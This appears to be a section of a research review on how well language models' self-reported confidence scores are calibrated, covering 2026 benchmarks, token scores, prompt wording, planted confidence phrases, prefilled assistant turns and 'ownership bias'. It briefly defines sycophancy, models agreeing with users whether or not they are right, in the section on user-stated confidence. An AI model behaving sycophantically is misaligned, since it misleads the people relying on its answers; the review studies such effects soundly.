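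### Frontier models in 2026

The best recent models are fairly well calibrated on some closed tasks, where they choose from a few given answers. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some questions required calculation or spatial reasoning, others required identifying a specific word from a well-known book, and the rest had practically unknowable answers, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

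Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. A model that guesses at random and always writes 25% would get 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent but smaller model, scored 0.367. One human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105.

The Brier score depends on both how often a model is right and how well it estimates its chance of being right, so these figures do not measure calibration alone. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. On the unknowable questions, models tended to report 25% confidence even though their guesses were right considerably more often than that.

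*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports median ECEs of 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5. The other 16 language models tested all had median ECEs above 0.157.

Newer models also did better in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). Most models tested in June were overconfident, by up to 29 points. In July, the mean confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was only 0.1 points above its accuracy, though overconfidence on some images could have cancelled out underconfidence on others. The July models' mean confidence was at most 12.4 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, so it separated the two only modestly.

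Calibration gets worse when questions are more open-ended or about the future. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were relatively well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but all six models tested were overconfident when they predicted dates and yes-or-no outcomes. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models as agents answering questions from evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all of its answers confidence scores of 90–100%, while Claude Fable 5 spread its scores more widely.

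Poorly calibrated scores can still help rank problems by how likely the model is to solve them. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) had a model estimate its chances of resolving 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its mean estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time, but its AUROC was 0.714. The model resolved three of the eight conjectures it put at 80–89%, and two of the 42 it put at 50–59%. With only nine successes, the ranking is uncertain, but it would fit a model that had some sense of relative difficulty and greatly overestimated its chances.

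### No neutral readout of internal certainty

Token scores are an obvious check on whether a self-report reflects internal certainty, but they change with the prompt. Kim and Kang tested how much this matters for comparisons between the two scores, using five open models and four question sets, which gives 20 settings. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model received a question and a request for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. It wrote both in one reply, after the labels "Guess:" and "Probability:".
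2. The researchers graded the guess. From then on, the guess, the written probability and the grade stayed fixed.
3. They placed the same guess after three different texts and read its token score each time. In the bare context, the user's turn contained the question and the word "Answer:". In the "Answer:" slot, that word moved to the start of the model's turn. The "Guess:" slot was the original prompt, under which the model had produced the guess.
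4. In each context, they calculated how much better or worse the written probability did than the token score.

The written probability was the same throughout, so any change in the comparison came from the token score. The table gives averages over the 20 settings.

| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Written probability | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token score, bare context | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token score, "Answer:" slot | 0.297 | 0.549 |
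| Token score, "Guess:" slot | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The written probability ranked answers better than the token score in the bare context, but worse in the "Guess:" slot. The token score's AUROC was higher in the slot in all 20 settings. Since AUROC depends only on how answers are ranked, the context must have changed which answers the model appeared surer of.

The average ECE of the token score was almost the same in the bare context and the "Guess:" slot, but there were large changes in individual settings. The size of the ECE gap between the two kinds of score averaged 0.304 in the bare context, and the move to the "Guess:" slot shifted the gap by 0.287 on average. In 8 of the 20 settings, the move changed which score was better calibrated. The token score was usually below the model's accuracy in the bare context and always above it in the "Guess:" slot. The higher scores in the "Guess:"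 slot were usually better calibrated than those in the bare context when the model got more than half the questions right, but never when it got fewer than half right.

Most of the change came from the instruction to give a short guess, and little from the request for a probability. This fits the 30-model study, in which removing the request for a confidence score left accuracy unchanged and had limited effects on the models' internal probabilities. Asking for confidence may therefore affect a model's certainty less than the rest of the prompt does.

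Kim and Kang conclude that "no context is a neutral token baseline". If a model rates its own answer, they recommend reading the token score under the prompt that produced the answer. This is sensible, but it favours that answer. They compared an answer produced in the "Guess:" slot with one the same model gave under a different prompt. The two had almost the same token score in the bare context, but the first scored 0.187 higher in the "Guess:" slot.

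Even with the context fixed, researchers must choose how to turn probabilities into a score. On a multiple-choice question, they can use the raw probability of the chosen letter or normalize it by dividing by the total probability of all the valid letters. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that this choice changed ECE by 0.149 on average. In an extreme case, Mistral-7B's ECE was 0.891 with the raw probability and 0.066 with the normalized one.

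There is therefore no neutral measure of internal certainty to check a self-report against. When a self-report and a token score disagree, the self-report may not reflect the model's certainty, or the token score may describe how the model behaves under a different prompt. Some comparisons are still useful. When Kim and Kang gave the models a list of options, the context changed the AUROC gap by only 0.043 on average and never changed which score ranked answers better. The weak correlation in the 30-model study comes from tasks with fixed options, so the context is less likely to explain it.

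### Response scale, wording and parsing

Self-reported scores also depend on how researchers ask for them. When asked for a score from 0 to 100, models use few of the available values. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its scores.

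GPT-5.2 gave a confidence score of 95 on 42% of questions and was right on 85% of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a score of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those, almost the same as its overall accuracy of 78%. A score of 100 from Gemini therefore seems to give little indication of whether a particular answer is correct. Dai and Wang nevertheless report an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. They averaged the results over three datasets, which may explain part of the difference.

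The researchers then raised the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60. The scores stayed clustered near the top, although a model that translated its certainty into the given range should have spread its answers over the new one. Models also still favored round numbers on unusual scales such as 0 to 73. This suggests that the scores reflect habits about numbers as well as any assessment of the answer.

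Dai and Wang found that a confidence scale from 0 to 20 worked best. They measured metacognitive efficiency, a ratio that is 1 when confidence ratings capture all the information the model has for the task. Replacing the 0–100 scale with 0–20 raised the ratio from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini. The improvement was small but appeared in every model. They calculated both parts of the ratio from the confidence ratings, so it may not mean quite what it does in research on people.

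The wording and timing of the request also matter. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked about it again in a separate call. DeepSeek's ECE was 0.029 when it gave the score with the answer, but 0.133 when it gave the score in the second call, where its scores were too low. The researchers then reworded the second request in two ways, asking either for the probability of being right on a 0–100 scale or for the probability of being wrong, which they subtracted from 1.

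Rewording the prompt changed the scores by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. If a system showed users only answers with a score of at least 0.8, this would have changed between 4% and 9% of its decisions about whether to show an answer. No version was best for both models. The first rewording raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 but lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927. The tone of a prompt and any example scores in it can also affect the scores that models report.

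A confidence score can be consistent across wordings without being a good one. Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of estimating confidence, including self-reports, on 11 models. Most methods gave similar scores when the prompt changed and the answer kept its meaning, but they also tended to give similar scores to answers with different meanings. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves, right answers scored only slightly higher than plausible wrong ones.

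A program usually has to extract the score from the model's reply, and sometimes it cannot. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that with one paraphrase of the prompt, extracting Mistral-7B's confidence succeeded only 0.2%, 0.6% and 4.6% of the time on three of five datasets. With other wordings, the rate was as high as 100%. Averaging over all the wordings would have given a moderate rate and hidden these failures.

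Kim and Kang's program looked for a number after the label "Probability:" and otherwise took the first number between 0 and 1 in the reply. It used this fallback for 331 of 19,604 answers, often because a model had put the probability in bold type. Leaving those answers out did not change their main result. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* excluded 14 wrong answers from its analysis of confident errors because they had no numerical score.

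Leaving out refusals and unreadable replies can make a model look better calibrated if it refuses hard questions most often. To avoid this, ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave each such reply a randomly chosen answer and a confidence of 25%. Most refusals came on the questions about words in books, and in most of those the model declined to reproduce the text because of copyright. The 25% is an imposed score and does not show that the model was unsure of the word.

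## What happens when the experimenter writes the confidence score?

An experimenter can impose a score before or after the model answers. If the experimenter types "I'm 90% sure it's" after the question about Belarus, those words are in the model's context when it names a city, and they can change which city it names. If the model answers "Minsk" first and the experimenter then adds "I'm 90% sure", the score comes too late to change the answer and can affect only what the model does next.

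Researchers have to measure different things depending on whether the imposed score comes before or after the answer. If it comes before, they can compare accuracy and the probabilities of possible answers with and without the score. If it comes after a fixed answer, the score cannot affect that answer's accuracy, so they have to look at the model's later behaviour, which may depend partly on whether the model treats the inserted words as its own.

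### If answers and scores fit one distribution

If a researcher inserts a confidence score before the answer, the score could change the answer even if the model were completely consistent. Suppose a model answers the same question 100 times and is right 60 times. It rates its confidence after each answer, and writes "90%" after 42 of the 60 right answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
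|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrote "90%" | 42 | 12 | 54 | 78% |
| Model wrote another score | 18 | 28 | 46 | 39% |
| All answers | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60% |

Of the 54 answers the model marked 90%, 42 (about 78%) were right. The score is too high, but it still helps identify correct answers, because the other answers were right only 39% of the time.

Now the researcher types "I'm 90% sure it's" before the model answers. Suppose that the model's behaviour in both orders fits one joint distribution, so that each combination of answer and score has the same probability whichever comes first:

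P(answer) × P(score given answer) = P(score) × P(answer given score)

The model would then be right 78% of the time after the planted "90%", compared with 60% with no planted score. Planting the score would have the same effect as asking the question repeatedly and keeping only the replies that the model marked 90%, so the model would not have learned anything about Belarus.

Training doesn't guarantee this consistency. A model learns to continue "I'm 90% sure it's" and "The capital is Minsk" from different passages, and people may write the two in different circumstances. Researchers can test whether accuracy after a planted "90%" matches the accuracy of the answers the model marked 90% itself. They can also let the model write both the answer and the score, and check whether its overall accuracy is the same in either order. In the example, it should be about 60% in both orders, since 54%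 × 78% + 46% × 39% ≈ 60%.

### Scores planted at random

The example uses a single question. Across many questions, a model's own scores can also show which questions are hard for it. An experimenter who assigns scores at random removes that information.

Suppose half the questions are easy for a model and half are hard. It gets 90% of the easy ones right and always reports 90% on them. It gets 30% of the hard ones right and always reports 30%. Its self-reported scores are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, and their AUROC is 0.81. The experimenter then replaces these scores with "90%" or "30%" at random, and the model gives the same answers as before. Each score now appears on an equal mix of easy and hard questions, so the model is right 60% of the time at both scores. ECE rises to 0.30 and AUROC falls to 0.5, although the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

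To bring the ECE back to 0, the model would have to be right on 90% of the questions labelled 90% and on only 30% of those labelled 30%. Half the questions labelled 30% are easy, so it would have to get many wrong that it could have answered correctly. Good "calibration" on randomly planted scores therefore measures how well the model follows the label rather than its self-knowledge.

In the numerical part of their 2023 experiment, Zhou and colleagues planted confidence levels of 0%, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% before the answer. They report poor ECEs, between 0.30 and 0.50. A model that ignored the planted number would do about the same. Its ECE would be 0.31 if it got half of the questions right at every level, and 0.50 if it got all of them right. The reported values therefore cannot show that the model misjudged its own knowledge.

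### Planted phrases in GPT-3 and GPT-4

The main part of the experiment used words instead of numbers. Zhou and colleagues took 200 questions each from TriviaQA, a set of Google searches and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and added 53 questions about capital cities. They kept only questions with one-word answers so they could read the probability of the right answer directly. They inserted each of 50 phrases at the start of the answer and counted the reply as correct if the right answer appeared in the next ten tokens.

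Their main model was the original GPT-3, a base model without chat training. Across the four sets, it was right 47% of the time after hedged phrases such as "I think it's" and 40% after confident ones such as "I'm certain it's". The gap was largest, at 17 points, on the capital cities, where GPT-3 scored 14% after "We realize it's" and 100% after many other phrases.

They repeated the test on TriviaQA with five more OpenAI models, including GPT-4. The first four models in the table are versions of GPT-3 in order of size, and davinci is the one in the main experiment.

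| Model | Right after confident phrases | Right after hedged phrases |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| babbage | 25.7% | 27.2% |
| curie | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| davinci | 39.2% | 46.8% |
| text-davinci-003 | 58.9% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4 | 79.3% | 82.2% |

Every model except the smallest did better with hedged phrases. The gap was 7.6 points for davinci but 2.9 for GPT-4, so the effect may have weakened as models improved.

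The two groups of phrases differ in more than confidence. Many of the confident phrases contain a factive verb, such as "know" or "realize", which presupposes that what follows is true. Davinci was right 34.7% of the time after phrases with factive verbs and 46.8% after the others, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the overall gap between the two groups to these verbs. Accuracy was also good after phrases that name a source, whether or not they sound confident. With "Online says it's", GPT-3 scored 66% on TriviaQA, slightly more than the 62.5% it scored with no phrase. On the *Jeopardy!* questions, it scored 45% with no phrase and 39% with the best phrase, the confident "It must be".

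### Comparing planted phrases with the model's own

If GPT-3's behaviour fitted one joint distribution, the effect of planted phrases would depend on how GPT-3 uses similar phrases itself. A model that mostly hedged its right answers could do better after a planted hedge and still fit that distribution. A smaller test by Zhou and colleagues suggests that GPT-3 did not use hedges this way.

The prompt gave GPT-3 about 50 worked examples. In one version, an example included a hedge if GPT-3 had given the correct answer a low probability. In another, an example included a confident phrase if that probability was high. GPT-3 then answered 100 new TriviaQA questions and generated the phrases itself. In the first version, it was right 74% of the time when it hedged and 83% when it did not. In the second, it was right about 80% of the time whether or not it added a confident phrase.

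When GPT-3 hedged on its own, its answers were weaker, but its confident phrases gave no useful information. If a single joint distribution covered both phrases and answers, hedges inserted by the experimenter should have led to worse answers than inserted confident phrases, but on TriviaQA they led to better ones.

The order also mattered. Average accuracy was 80% when the phrase came after the answer and 63% when it came before. If GPT-3 followed a joint distribution over answers and phrases, accuracy would be the same in both orders. Neither comparison is exact, because the worked examples changed the prompt considerably and had to change when the phrase moved. Still, a 17-point difference is hard to explain if GPT-3 treated the two orders as equivalent.

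The numerical phrases fit the idea of a joint distribution better, and they make a cleaner test because only the number changes. Accuracy was much lower at 0% than at 10%, usually peaked between 70% and 90%, and fell at 100%. In 21 of 28 combinations of phrase and question set, GPT-3 gave the right answer a lower probability after "100%" than after "90%". The stated percentages were still far from the actual accuracy. For example, after "I'm 90% sure it's", GPT-3 was right on 57% of the TriviaQA questions.

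### Why confident phrases lowered accuracy

Unfamiliar wording alone does not explain the results. Zhou and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 handled unusual phrases badly by measuring each phrase's perplexity, which is how improbable the text is to the model. Perplexity had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.03).

They also measured the probability GPT-3 gave to the right answer. When it answered correctly, this probability averaged 53% after hedged phrases and 55% after confident ones on TriviaQA, and 47% and 51% on *Jeopardy!* questions. After a hedge, GPT-3 also spread the remaining probability more evenly over the alternatives. The planted hedges thus seem to have made its token scores less confident, as their wording suggests, even though its accuracy was higher after them. Part of the difference in probability may be a selection effect. If the extra questions GPT-3 got right after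 hedges were harder, they would have lowered the average by themselves.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to GPT-3 imitating how people use these phrases online. They read 100 examples of "I'm sure" in questions on Stack Exchange, and in 34 of them the writer was admitting ignorance or trying to fit in, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". A model trained on many such posts might associate "I'm sure" with people who don't know the answer.

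The counts for individual phrases support this explanation less strongly than the totals do. "I know" accounts for 245 of the 280 confident phrases per million words in Stack Exchange questions, and it was not one of the 50 planted phrases. "I'm sure" is nearly as common in answers (15.0) as in questions (17.5), and "it must be" is more common in answers (14.3) than in questions (7.8).

The explanation for "100%" has more direct support. Of 100 passages containing the figure, 44 also contained a negation, and half of these expressed uncertainty, as in "I'm not 100% sure". Only three expressed complete certainty. This could explain why accuracy fell when the confidence score rose from 90% to 100%, but the evidence is still correlational. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to train a model on text that uses "100%" differently and see whether the drop disappeared.

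### Inconsistent effects in newer models

Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tested similar planted phrases on newer models, including instruction-tuned ones. They wrote a full statement for each possible answer, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran", and calculated the probability the model assigned to each one, without having it generate an answer. The most probable statement counted as the model's answer, and its share of the total probability counted as the model's confidence.

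They then added "possibly" or "certainly" to every statement, or began it with "I'm x% confident that", where x was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100. Adding "possibly" improved calibration fairly consistently. "I'm 0% confident" had smaller effects that varied by model. Kissling and colleagues suggest that such numerical phrases are rare in training text, so models have less opportunity to learn what they mean. Unexpectedly, adding "certainly" made the instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion parameters less overconfident.

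Most of the models were already overconfident, so anything that spread their probabilities more evenly was likely to reduce the calibration error. The improvement from "possibly" therefore does not show that the models treated the word as a description of their own uncertainty.

Kissling and colleagues also say that larger models begin to align their confidence with such cues, while smaller ones do not. The Gemma results do not fit that pattern well. They tested no model with more than 12 billion parameters, and the models chose between fixed statements, which is quite different from answering a question in a conversation. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how a planted phrase would affect a current frontier model's answers.

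### Praise, criticism and irrelevant text

Experimenters can also influence a self-reported score without writing it themselves. They can steer activations or train the model on assigned labels, but a few words in the prompt are often enough.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* tested short remarks placed before the task. Some criticised the model ("Your last answer was full of mistakes"), some praised it ("You are a genius"), and some were nonsense ("Square circles can run faster than triangles"). Another version of the prompt told the model to make its reported confidence reflect its final probabilities. The table gives averages for three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on eight tasks.

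| Addition to the prompt | Mean reported confidence (0–10) | Correlation with token score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.266 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.146 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.130 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.178 |
| Instruction to reflect probabilities | 8.40 | 0.223 |

Praise raised reported confidence the most, but criticism and nonsense about square circles also raised it, so much of the increase may come from having any extra text before the task rather than from flattery. Praise raised the average by only 0.16 points more than an irrelevant remark did, and the study did not test whether that difference could be due to chance.

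The changes in average confidence were small, but the correlation between confidence and the token score fell by about half after criticism or praise, so the confidence scores became a worse guide to which answers the model assigned the highest probability. Telling the model to reflect its probabilities did not help, and the small changes in that row could be due to chance.

### Copied example scores

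Researchers often include worked examples in a prompt to show the model what format to use, and each example needs a confidence score. The 30-model study varied these scores systematically on three tasks. When two examples had the same score, models reported nearly the same confidence every time. A very high example score raised most reported scores to between 8 and 10. Example scores that were close but not identical worked best.

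The researchers used 5 and 6 as the example scores in one of their main prompts, 4 and 5 in another, and a single 2 for instruction-tuned models. They chose these values partly because they gave a higher correlation between reported confidence and token scores on three tasks. Those tasks were also among the eight in the main experiment, so the correlations there may be slightly higher than they would have been with arbitrary example scores.

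Some models copy the confidence scores in the prompt's examples. In *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024) compared 17 ways of asking 11 models for their confidence. Their prompt with five examples used the scores 47%, 89%, 77%, 24% and 8%. Models rarely choose such numbers themselves, so copies are easy to spot. The smallest model, Gemma 1.1 with 2 billion parameters, copied them so often that removing those replies left relatively few to analyse.

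Yang and colleagues removed every reply whose score matched one in the examples. This removes exact copies, but it would miss replies where the model saw 47% and wrote 45% or 50%. A better check is to change the example scores and see whether the reported scores move with them.

Including examples in the prompt made the confidence scores of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters less reliable, but it helped models with 32 billion or more. The larger models probably did not learn from the examples which answers deserve high confidence, since one example gave a score of 89% to the answer "Environment of Italy" for Europe's largest silk producer. The examples may have helped by showing that the models could use the whole range of scores. The best prompt for the larger models combined examples, a request for a probability, and a list of sources of uncertainty to consider. It reduced their calibration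 error to about 7 points.

### Instructions to be cautious or confident

Experimenters can also tell the model directly to give higher or lower scores. *SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared a neutral prompt with prompts telling models to be very cautious, cautious, confident or very confident. The very cautious prompt included the instruction to "assign low confidence to most of your answers".

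For example, on an object-counting task with the neutral prompt, GPT-3.5 reported 100% confidence in answers that were right only about half the time. With the very cautious prompt, answers it scored at 100% were right about 90% of the time, and answers it scored at 10% were right about 10% of the time. ECE fell by 16% and AUROC rose by 29%.

The lower ECE is not surprising, because an overconfident model becomes better calibrated if it lowers all its scores by a suitable amount. The higher AUROC is more interesting, because the instruction was the same for every question and so could not indicate which answers were wrong. GPT-3.5 must have determined which answers got low scores, so it apparently had information about their correctness that it did not express when it wrote 100% after nearly every answer. However, it produced its answer and its score in the same reply, so the instruction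 may have changed how it counted as well as how it rated the result.

The full *SteerConf* method asks each question with all five prompts and combines the replies:

final score = mean confidence × answer agreement × confidence consistency

Answer agreement is the share of the five replies that give the most common answer. Confidence consistency is 1 / (1 + σ/μ), where μ is the mean of the five scores and σ is their standard deviation. For example, if the five prompts produce scores of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, and four of the five answers are "Minsk", answer agreement is 0.8. The mean score is also 0.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.18, so confidence consistency is about 0.82. The final score is the product of answer agreement, the mean score and confidence consistency, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.82, or about 0.52.

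A good result from this formula can't be credited to the model's self-reports alone, because answer agreement is a form of resampling agreement and may improve the score even if the reported numbers are largely uninformative. Neither of the last two factors can exceed 1, so the final score is never higher than the mean of the reported scores. This helps when the model is overconfident, but would worsen the calibration of an underconfident one.

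### Forcing the model to report a score

If a model accepts prefill, an experimenter can write "Minsk. My confidence that this is correct, in per cent, is" in the assistant's turn and let the model complete the sentence. The score is self-reported because the model generates the number, even though the experimenter decides whether there is a report, when it comes and that it is in the first person.

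The planted words are the same for every question, so they cannot explain differences between the scores, but they can push all the scores in one direction. For example, after "I'm absolutely certain, so my confidence is", the model nominally chooses the number, but few numbers other than 100 would make sense.

Using the first person may matter less than the rest of the wording. Zhou and colleagues compared planted phrases with and without "I" or "we" and found no consistent difference in accuracy across their four question sets. They did not test whether the first person affects a confidence score that the model then writes itself.

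A forced request also lets researchers ask for confidence where the model would not normally give it. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) did this with reasoning models in *Reasoning Shift*. They cut the last 64 tokens from a piece of reasoning and inserted a prompt that asked for the model's confidence. They kept the reasoning the same and varied the surrounding text to see whether that text alone affected the score. They also had the model choose the most probable token at each step, which removes random variation between runs.

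In a related test, Rodionov and colleagues cut the end off the reasoning in the same way, but let Qwen3-32B continue it for another 64 tokens. When the prompt contained only the problem, the model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time. With 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare before the problem, it did so 46% of the time, and it wrote words such as "wait" and "but" about half as often. The reasoning before the cut was identical, so the irrelevant text must have changed how readily the model checked its work. Experimenters who compare forced confidence scores therefore have to keep the whole prompt the same, including parts that seem irrelevant to the question.

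### Confidence stated by a user

The score can also come from the user, who might write "I'm 90% sure the capital of Belarus is Vilnius. What do you think?" This combines an imposed score with a supplied answer. If the model replies "Vilnius", it may have responded to the name of the city, to the number, or to the user having an opinion at all. Sycophancy is the tendency of models to agree with users whether or not the users are right.

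To isolate the effect of the number, an experimenter can keep the answer "Vilnius" and change the confidence score from 90% to 10% or 50%. The praise and criticism in the 30-model study cannot be used to measure this effect, because they were about the model's earlier work and not the question it was about to answer.

Even a clear effect of the number would not prove sycophancy, because a user's confidence can be real evidence. Suppose a model considers only two cities and gives Minsk a probability of 80% and Vilnius 20%. If users who say they are 90% sure are right nine times out of ten, the probability of Vilnius after the user's remark is:

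(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

The model would be right to switch to Vilnius. If such users are right only six times out of ten, the same calculation gives 0.27, and the model should stay with Minsk. An experimenter therefore needs to know, or tell the model, how reliable the stated confidence is before treating a switch as a mistake.

The model's own score after the user's remark is also hard to interpret. If the user says 90% and the model then reports 90%, the model may have reassessed its answer or copied the number. Copying would be easier to detect if the user gave an unusual value such as 73%, as it was for Yang and colleagues with the unusual example scores.

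## Can a model tell its own words from words put in its mouth?

Whether a model can tell a planted score from one of its own depends on how transformers, the type of neural network behind chat models, process text.

### Identical text gives identical states

A transformer computes its activations at each position from its fixed weights and the tokens up to that position. Once the software has added the model's "90" to the text, the network processes it as input, just as it would process a "90" that a person had typed, and has no record of where the token came from.

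Suppose a model answers "Minsk" and reports 90% confidence. The experimenter then opens a new session and enters the same question, answer and score in the same turns. Every token matches, so the model's activations and next-token probabilities match too. The model therefore cannot distinguish the replayed score from the original, even with better introspection.

This only holds if the whole context is the same. If the model reasoned before it answered and the experimenter replays only the answer and the score, the contexts differ. A missing space can also change how the software splits the text into tokens. Even when the text is identical, rounding can cause small differences. When Kim and Kang scored identical answer strings in the same context, the token scores differed by up to 0.010 if the software processed several inputs at once, but did not differ for the model they ran one input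 at a time.

A planted score that is not a replay can be detected only if the model was unlikely to write that score itself. Suppose that after "Minsk", the model would write 80% with probability 0.3, 90% with probability 0.6 and 100% with probability 0.1. In half of the trials, the model writes the score, and in the other half, the experimenter plants one of the ten values from 10% to 100% at random. A planted 20% is easy to spot because the model would never write it, but a planted 90% is not, because the model would often write 90% itself.

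The best possible detector depends on how much the two sets of probabilities differ:

D = ½ × Σ |probability that the model writes the score − probability that the experimenter plants it|

Best balanced accuracy = (1 + D) / 2

Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of planted scores and the share of the model's own scores that the detector correctly identifies. In the example, D is 0.7, so the best balanced accuracy is 85%. If the experimenter instead planted scores of 80%, 90% and 100% with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, D would be 0.1 and the best balanced accuracy would be 55%, barely better than guessing. A real model may do worse than these limits because it has to detect the mismatch and use it.

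### Models react to text they would not have written

Models respond to how well text fits their own predictions. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of models' next-token probabilities while the models read different texts. Lower entropy means the model is more certain about what comes next. Entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability, and about 0.69 nats (the unit they used) if two tokens have half each.

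Five chat models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, answered the same 20 prompts. Each model then read all five sets of replies in the assistant's turn. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own replies. It is unlikely that this happened because one model's writing was easier to predict, since all five models would then have had their lowest entropy on that model's replies.

The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no such difference, so the effect seems to come from later training. The effect was also essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters, but reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion.

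G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to an internal representation of how surprising the latest token was, given the model's earlier predictions. Changing this representation changed the entropy of the output. They also found that chat models largely settle on the topic of a reply before writing its first token, and that a prefill on another topic raises entropy.

All of this is consistent with the identical-token argument. A model's own replies are full of tokens to which it gave high probability, while another model's replies contain more tokens to which it gives low probability. But if someone typed out exactly the reply the model would have written, the model would process it the same way as its own.

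In calibration experiments, planted text can affect a token score through its style as well as its meaning. If an experimenter plants a sentence that says what the model would have said but in unfamiliar wording, the model may become less certain about the words that follow. A lower token score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become less sure of the answer.

### Confidence depends on whose turn contains the answer

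The markers that show who is speaking are tokens too, so moving an answer from the user's turn to the assistant's changes the input, even if the answer stays the same. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this affects the confidence of six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

The main test measured a model's confidence in each of the four options of an MMLU question, both when the option was in the assistant's turn and when it was in the user's turn. The measures were P(True), a percentage and a phrase. The table shows how much higher average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The last row is from a separate test on OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

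| Questions | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, four options | 0.158 | 0.181 | 0.268 |
| MMLU, no options shown | 0.075 | 0.165 | 0.196 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.195 | 0.101 | 0.135 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.094 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| MMLU, four options, GPT-5.2 | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.222 |

The gap varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With confidence given as a percentage on the main MMLU test, the gap was 0.354 for Qwen3 30B but only 0.015 for Llama 3.1 70B.

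Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias" and describe it as overconfidence in the model's own answers. But they placed all four options in the assistant's turn, and the model would have chosen at most one of them. The main test therefore measures the effect of attributing an answer to the model, whether or not the model would have given it. The model's confidence in some wrong options was near 0 in the user's turn but as high as 60% in the assistant's turn.

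The two versions differed in wording as well as in which turn contained the answer. When asking for a percentage or a phrase, the researchers referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. They also opened the first by asking the model to answer the question, and the second by stating that the question came with an answer. Any of these changes could have contributed to the gap. An experimenter could separate their effects by moving the answer without changing "your" to "the", or by changing the wording without moving the answer.

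The researchers suggest that a model trusts an answer in its own turn because it assumes it would not have generated an answer it doubted. Another possibility is that models learn to associate the assistant's turn with good answers, because most answers there in chat training are good. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

They recommend putting the answer in the user's turn to get better-calibrated scores. On the main MMLU test, this reduced average ECE by 0.098 for P(True), 0.179 for percentages and 0.261 for phrases. But only one option in four is correct, and the models' average confidence was far above 25%, so lower scores alone would have reduced ECE, as with instructions to be cautious.

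The models look worse by Brier score. With the answer in the user's turn, they averaged 0.208 for P(True), 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for phrases. Only the phrases did better than the 0.1875 that a constant confidence of 25% would get, and only slightly.

### Why retyping a model's answer barely changes its score

Kim and Kang kept the answer in the assistant's turn but wrote it themselves instead of having the model write it. They reused their "Guess:" and "Probability:" format and let the model fill in only the number. They did not state in the prompt who had written the answer.

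Supplying the answer that the model had originally given changed its mean confidence by at most 0.022 in any of the 20 combinations of model and question set. On average, 96.9% of the individual scores did not change. Under the identical-token argument, a score should not change if the text before it is exactly the same. Here the text sometimes differed because some models had originally left out the labels or used bold type, which may explain the remaining changes.

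This result is compatible with the ownership bias. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues changed which turn an answer appeared in and the wording around it, so the model received different tokens. Kim and Kang put the model's own answer back where it had been, so the tokens were nearly the same. Together, the experiments suggest that confidence depends on how the conversation presents an answer, not on who wrote it.

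Kim and Kang also supplied answers that the model had not given. Average confidence was only 0.056 higher for a correct reference answer than for another model's wrong answer to the same question. The correct answer scored higher in about 32% of pairs, the two tied in 46%, and the wrong answer scored higher in 22%. Confidence was much lower when the supplied answer belonged to an unrelated question, averaging 0.183 compared with 0.761 for plausible wrong answers. The scores therefore depended on an answer's content, but mostly on whether it was plausible.

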